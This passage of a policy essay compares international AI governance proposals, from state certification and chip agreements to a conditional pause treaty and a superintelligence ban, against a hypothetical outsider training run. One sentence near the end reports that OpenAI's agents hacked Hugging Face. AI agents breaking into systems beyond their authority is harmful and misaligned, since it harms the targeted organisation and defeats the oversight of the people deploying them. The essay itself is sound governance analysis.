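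A weak division of labour wastes effort, especially for small countries that cannot send experts to every meeting, but it also provides backups. The UN's Global Dialogue, for instance, currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. If members do not renew it, they can continue some of the same conversations at the G20 or the telecommunications agency, ITU. A backup test method is useful only if others can compare its results. The argument for one central body is largely that it would avoid these problems of duplication.

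Overlap is therefore most useful while governments are still learning, because they can try several approaches and copy the best. It becomes more expensive once companies have to comply with the resulting rules.

### Links between the blocs

Rival groups can avoid some of these losses without a common treaty, for example through mutual recognition, in which each side accepts the other's test results. In the ten-state example, two groups of five would recover the whole gain of 4.5 per state if a foreign result were as useful as a domestic one. If it were only half as useful, each state would still gain 2.

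The EU and the United States signed an agreement of this kind in 1998. Each kept its own product rules but agreed to let the other's laboratories test products against them. This worked for telecommunications equipment but failed for electrical safety, largely because the American workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories itself. Since two allies could not agree on who should test electrical products, the United States and China are unlikely to start by accepting each other's tests of unreleased frontier models.

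Government testers in both countries could begin by running their own methods on the same publicly downloadable models and comparing the scores. They would learn where their methods disagree without needing access to secret weights. The international network of AI institutes has already done joint exercises, though without China. At the ITU's July summit in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool evaluation tools and invited organisations worldwide to join. A joint exercise between the network and this initiative would be a modest step. For biological risks, testers might have to share only the scores, because the questions could help an attacker.

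A common incident report would be easier still. Participants in the July discussion warned that different reporting methods could make it impossible to compare incidents across countries. New York and California have coordinated their definitions, and the OECD has a classification that others could adopt. According to the same discussion, Chinese AI law also uses the broad categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in international safety reports. American and Chinese experts both attend the ISO/IEC committee that is working on what data an incident report should contain. If they agree on a format, the incident channel between Washington and Beijing could use it, and so could members of WAICO and Pax Silica.

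After the Chernobyl disaster, companies and state utilities from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. They share reports of accidents and near misses in confidence and inspect one another's plants. This required no treaty between their governments. But most of these operators sold electricity in separate markets, and each knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn its own public against nuclear power. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival's accident might bring them business. They would probably share information about outside attacks before they shared their own mistakes.

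## Complete designs for advanced AI compared

Several authors have proposed complete plans for governing advanced AI, and every plan needs a way to deal with states that stay outside it. To compare the plans, suppose a rich country outside the agreement trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. The run takes a little over three months on 30,000 H100 chips the country already owns. The model exceeds every danger threshold the plans specify, and nobody outside the country has tested it.

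### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. To earn a certificate, a state would have to pass and enforce laws that meet minimum standards. In their example, the laws would require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computers to an unlicensed developer.

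Most of the law in this plan is domestic, and the organisation might not need a treaty. ISO began without one, as did ICANN, the private body that manages internet domain names. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to check companies on its behalf.

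A few like-minded states could start the organisation. Trager and colleagues also recommend a global summit, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. Membership would then grow because members would refuse AI products from uncertified states and stop selling those states chips. Members that failed to apply these restrictions could lose their own certificates. This rule makes enforcement more reliable, but if a large market left, the remaining members would have to apply the restrictions to it, and some might leave instead.

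In the test case, nobody stops the training. The country loses access to new chips and cannot sell its model in members' markets. These losses may not matter to it for several years. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it does not apply if the army runs the project. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer and hope a civilian regime would test methods for them.

The import ban is probably the weakest part. Although regulators can block an uncertified chatbot, customs officers cannot tell which model wrote the software in an imported washing machine, so members would have to make companies trace their AI suppliers. Members would also be tempted to exempt a trading partner as large as the United States or China.

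### Four linked institutions

Belfield would start with domestic law. Before a large training run, developers would have to assess its risks and, eventually, get a regulator's approval. An international agency would then align the national rules and inspect companies and data centres. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would also help countries share in the technology's benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, suppliers would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to states that met the agency's requirements. Finally, the United States and its allies would combine their largest training runs in a joint project with private companies.

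The chip agreement needs few founding members. The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and reports from six companies would be enough to start a register. Belfield estimates that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so most of the chip trade could continue as before. Supplier states would have a reason to cooperate, because a "compute haven" with no safety rules could undercut their own companies, as tax havens undercut tax systems.

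Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because the United States and China are generally hostile to each other, China objects to export controls, and Americans fear espionage. However, the chip agreement would let China regain access to chips by accepting inspections, an option the existing controls don't offer.

Suppliers could respond to the outsider's training run by refusing to sell the country more chips. Its data centre would become outdated, but the model would already exist. Two of Belfield's later steps would help more in a future case. New chips could be designed to slow down or stop unless their digital certificate is regularly renewed. Suppliers could also sell outsiders chips with slow connections between them, which would make it hard to combine thousands for training. Neither measure would affect the 30,000 ordinary chips the country already has.

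The plan depends on early steps that have partly been reversed. The United States has dropped its rule on reporting large training runs, and the AI summits no longer concentrate on safety. Belfield expects the joint project to be more legitimate than a purely national one, but Washington's sudden ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed allies how dependent they could become. They would probably want a guaranteed say over access before moving their own developers into the project.

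### A treaty that can pause a model

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could keep building more capable models unless a government AI institute found the risks unacceptable, in which case the state would have to make sure the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need both the United States and China to be effective.

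The institutes would also set the computing threshold above which the rules apply, and revise it as training became more efficient. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals for international agreements differed ten-thousandfold on the lowest threshold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Above the threshold, public testers would examine each model during development, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used.

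The hardest part is deciding when to pause. The proposal requires the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable. Many test results would establish neither. For example, a model might answer difficult questions about viruses without anyone knowing whether it could help an amateur make one. Development would continue if the institute had the burden of proof, but if the developer had it, development would stop until the developer could show that the model is safe.

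Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions on whether regulation should depend on evidence of danger or of safety. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need strong evidence of danger before they intervene, and suggests tests that would convince a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with AI could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Their rule is more cautious, but with today's tests it could stop almost every new frontier model, and governments that want those models would be reluctant to accept it.

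Each institute would also mostly judge companies from its own country, because governments are unlikely to give foreign testers full access to unreleased models. China and the United States would therefore each have to trust the other's institute when it decided not to pause a model from its own country.

The outside country in the test case owns its chips. If it had rented computers from a company in a member state, the company would have reported the run and the member could have stopped it. Members might notice the country's chip purchases or electricity use, but they could not audit the model, and the recommended provisions include no penalty for outsiders. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and shared benefits are the most promising ways to attract new members. Members would still have to decide whether to keep their own models on hold while the outsider used its model freely.

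### A ban led by the United States and China

The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

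The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper limit, so small unmonitored clusters seem harmless at first.

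Clusters of 16 chips would not stay harmless if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in 67 days. The draft therefore also bans research that would enable such progress, and limits medium-sized training runs to approved methods. Many scientists would object to these restrictions, but without them a limit on computing power would become ineffective within a few years.

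The United States and China would form the first executive council, and each would have a veto. A technical body below the council would propose changes to the limits. Its director could make urgent changes immediately, but these would expire after 30 days unless the council approved them. This would let the technical rules change quickly while the two governments kept the final decision.

The draft lets any member request an inspection at short notice, but the council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. Both countries would still have continuous monitoring, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services, which would catch some violations. But either government might refuse to stop its own research if it expected the other to block inspections.

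Other states would join because the two largest AI powers could offer them security and access to permitted AI, or impose sanctions. Outsiders could not buy AI chips. If a state went ahead anyway, members could use "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, these are meant as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

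This is the only plan that explicitly authorises members to stop the outsider's run by force. Intelligence agencies would have about three months to find the data centre, and members would then have to choose between letting the run finish and attacking a country that had not signed the agreement. The draft argues that the right of self-defence can justify acting early against superintelligence. Many international lawyers would disagree, because the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". If the outsider had nuclear weapons, an attack could also cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent.

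Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this agreement and suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency. They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the agreement. The idea of a ban has since reached Congress. Maura Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on a bill introduced in September that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would bind only people and companies within American jurisdiction.

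### Designs without a centre

The Carnegie Endowment would rely on the existing regime complex, in which different institutions handle different tasks. Some of these institutions' declarations and norms might later become binding law. To limit contradictions, countries would negotiate common principles early.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2025) compares this arrangement to the internet because information can take another route if one fails. Governments can also copy whichever experiments succeed. The paper gives standards bodies a larger role and calls for poorer countries to have a larger part in them. Coalitions would start with the states whose agreement is essential and expand outwards in circles. For limits on military AI, the paper names the United States and China as the core.

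The comparison with the internet is less reassuring about safety than about flexibility. The internet's loose governance worked well for moving data between networks, which is mostly a coordination problem. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later, and that the network helped harmful information spread. A dangerous AI model could spread before anyone added such protections.

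Snower and Twomey (2026), in *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI*, give coalitions a more definite role. They regard global coordination as infeasible and national regulation as insufficient, and call coalition-based governance a second-best but effective solution. Members would share compatible standards and the infrastructure for controlling data, and coordinate enforcement. Access to trade would depend on compliance, which the coalition would press for through monitoring or, more forcefully, sanctions. This design resembles certification but starts from a coalition instead of a new worldwide organisation. Its success would depend on whether the coalition had a market or supply that outsiders needed.

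After the outsider's training run, the Carnegie and Brookings designs would probably produce several responses at once. The UN might hold a meeting, chip suppliers might restrict sales, and AI institutes might warn other governments about the model. No institution would be required to act, and a large power could protect the outsider by blocking the strongest measures. Snower and Twomey's coalition would at least have trade penalties ready. These could discourage a second run but would come too late to prevent the first.

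### Amodei's proposal to the Security Council

Dario Amodei offered a shorter plan at the Security Council's meeting in September. According to Xinhua, he called for narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He proposed global standards for testing for misuse and loss of control, and asked that countries notify one another of AI incidents that affect global security.

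This plan is more inclusive than the coalition of democracies in Amodei's June essay, which Ryan criticised for leaving out the countries that verification would have to cover. The two plans could work together, with a universal agreement on biological weapons and a smaller group sharing chips and sensitive test results. Amodei did not say who would write the standards or what would happen to a country that ignored them.

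The ban on biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 already cover most of it. A new agreement would add more if it required governments to test models, before release, for the ability to help make these weapons.

The outsider in the test case would not break such a ban just by training a model, even if it had signed. Other states would learn anything only if the outsider allowed an evaluation or reported an accident. The proposal would be better at preventing misunderstandings between cooperative states than at restraining an uncooperative one.

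Amodei's company would have to follow these rules and would also have a lot of influence over them. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites analysts and former government evaluators who think the two companies are seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Their suspicion is a good reason to keep developers from controlling the tests, but a weak argument against the proposal. Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

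### One central body or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental and other regimes to compare a single global institution with many smaller ones on six criteria. The table adds what has happened in AI since they wrote.

| Criterion | Which it favours | Earlier example | AI governance since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
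| Political power | One body | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures that might conflict with WTO rules | The UN's new AI bodies cannot bind anyone |
| Cost of taking part | One body | Hundreds of environmental treaties strain small governments | States face more than a hundred AI institutions |
| Speed and ability to adapt | Many | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 from 1986 | The Council of Europe's convention is still not in force |
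| Wide membership or strict rules | Many | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join | All 193 UN members joined a dialogue that requires nothing of them |
| Choice of forum | Depends | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to the WTO over poorer ones' protests | Russia preferred the General Assembly to the Security Council |
| Consistent policy | Depends | The ozone treaty encouraged coolants that warm the climate, until a 2016 amendment | AI institutes test models together, but without China |

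The strongest argument for a single body is that it could have enough authority to make its rules matter, and the strongest against is that governments might create a bad one and be unable to replace it, which Cihon and colleagues call "a fate worse than fragmentation". A weak institution can block a better one because governments can point to it as proof that they have acted.

They also describe a middle course, in which states split a subject into separate agreements so that the most powerful states can join at least some. For now, they recommend checking whether different institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions work together and whether they fill gaps on their own initiative.

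Six years later, open conflict between rules is still limited, partly because most of the rules require so little. The AI institutes cooperate with each other, as do the members of ISO's committee, but cooperation between rival political groups is weaker. No treaty in force restricts the training of dangerous models, which remains the most serious gap. A central body might not have filled that gap either, because the same governments would have had to create it and give it the necessary powers.

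Even an advisory body took years to set up. Canada and France proposed an international AI panel in 2018, the United States rejected it at the G7 in 2019, and the idea moved to the OECD. The UN created its scientific panel only in 2025.

Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, sees the current arrangement more favourably. He argues that different forums are converging on how to use AI for shared problems without requiring identical rules, and that this distributed system is more resilient. His argument is more convincing for uses of AI that governments want than for limits that some of them oppose. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes combining scattered initiatives in one framework agreement with annexes. The annexes would allow for separate subjects, but governments would still have to agree on the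 framework.

The better choice may depend on the task. A shared format for incident reports would save work and would not require any government to give up a dangerous model. Giving one body power over all frontier training would require far more trust, and that body's mistakes would affect everyone.

### The case against designing treaties in advance

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks most of these plans rest on a misunderstanding of the problem. They aim for a set of rules that would satisfy every government, but he thinks no such set currently exists because national interests conflict too much. He points to the naval arms race after the First World War. Good arguments for stopping it had little effect until 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

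He argues that the United States can regulate its developers at home and sees little to gain from others' AI rules. A Chinese proposal would make the United States suspicious of any country that supported it. Middle powers have too little knowledge and leverage to force an agreement on either country. Chatham House gives some support to this view, noting that the United States has withdrawn from climate agreements and the World Health Organization while China strengthens its own parallel institutions, and that the EU's approach has gained little lasting support elsewhere.

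Governments also disagree about how important AI is. When the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips, it put India in the middle group and split EU countries between groups. Leicht expected countries to negotiate urgently over their placement but saw hardly any do so. He concluded that many foreign ministries had not understood what was at stake.

Finally, governments change their minds about AI faster than they can negotiate. They may begin negotiating a treaty as consumer protection and later see it as a matter of jobs or national security. Heads of government then reopen terms their officials had already agreed. Leicht says this happened to the EU's AI Act, which almost failed.

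Leicht expects successful agreements to be narrow reactions to a crisis, such as a major cyberattack or terrorists obtaining a dangerous model. His preferred example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and had American, Russian and Chinese support. He therefore thinks experts should prepare short proposals that leaders can use separately at an emergency summit. Such summits can go badly, and he warns that the Treaty of Versailles came from similarly rushed and political talks.

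Events since he wrote support parts of this argument. The United States still rejects new global structures, and its September agreement with China was narrow. The agreement on an incident channel came two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which fits his theory, although Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start a dialogue. His point about awareness looks weaker now that most governments raise AI in their UN speeches, but knowing more about AI could make governments less willing to give up its advantages.

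The best reply draws on his own example, the Iran deal, which could work because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had trained inspectors, tested methods and decades of experience. Leaders cannot create those in a night of crisis talks. The agency took about thirteen years to produce its model agreement on comprehensive inspections. Preparing test methods, chip records and inspection techniques in advance would make a reactive agreement more useful, even if no preventive treaty succeeds.

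Waiting for a crisis is also dangerous if the first crisis is irreversible. Leicht recognises that waiting until everyone understands AI may mean waiting too long, but that risk does not make governments readier to act. Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to concrete harm, and therefore recommend starting with incident reports. The disagreement is mostly about how much effort should go into full treaties in the meantime. Few governments would sign one now, so more of that effort should probably go into pieces that several agreements could use.

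### Whether a partial regime only slows the careful

Another objection is that the states most worried about AI would restrain themselves while others caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would reach the same level in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They use these estimates to argue for worldwide enforcement.

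A coalition can gain more time if it also slows the outsiders. If a chip embargo halved the speed at which they caught up, a six-month lead would last a year. The gain would be smaller if outsiders could copy published research or steal the leading models, so better security would also help. An embargo could backfire by pushing an outsider to build its own chip industry.

The force of the objection depends on what the coalition requires of its members. A developer with a six-month lead could spend one month on safety tests and still be ahead, but it would lose that lead if it stopped for three years. A small coalition can therefore require serious testing, incident reporting and better security, which would reduce accidents among its own developers whatever outsiders did. It could not sustain a long halt without including or restraining everyone close to the frontier.

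### The designs side by side

In the table, the last column refers to the country that trained its model outside the agreement.

| Design | Law | Standard | Who starts and how it grows | Enforcement | Weakest point | What happens to the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | Mainly domestic licensing | Minimum rules for certified states | Like-minded states; others join to keep trading | Import bans and chip controls | Tracing AI inside other products | Keeps its model but loses trade |
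| Four institutions | Domestic rules and a chip agreement | Safeguards set by an agency | The US and allied chip suppliers; others join for chips | Inspections and denial of chips | American commitment | Keeps its model but falls behind later |
| Conditional treaty | Duty to pause unsafe models | Computing threshold and model tests | The US and China; others join for trade and benefits | Each state pauses its own developers | Deciding when a risk is unacceptable | No set penalty |
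| Superintelligence ban | Prohibition on large training runs and some research | Computing limits and approved methods | The US and China; others join for benefits or under pressure | Monitoring, sanctions and possibly force | Political will and the risk of war | Sanctions, sabotage or attack |
| Carnegie's regime complex | Some norms may become treaties | Several bodies write them | Existing institutions; membership varies by subject | Left to each institution | Gaps and rival forums | Several responses, none guaranteed |
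| Brookings's network | Mostly national | Open international standards bodies | Core states; coalitions widen in circles | Left to each coalition | Nobody has to act | Warnings, then perhaps a coalition |
| Coalition-based governance | Coordinated enforcement across countries | Compatible rules and data controls | Willing states; trade attracts others | Trade conditions and sanctions | Needs a market that outsiders want | Trade penalties after the run |
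| Amodei's proposal | Narrow universal bans | Common tests and incident notices | All states, on points they already accept | Verification, with no stated penalty | States that refuse evaluation | Breaks no rule by training alone |
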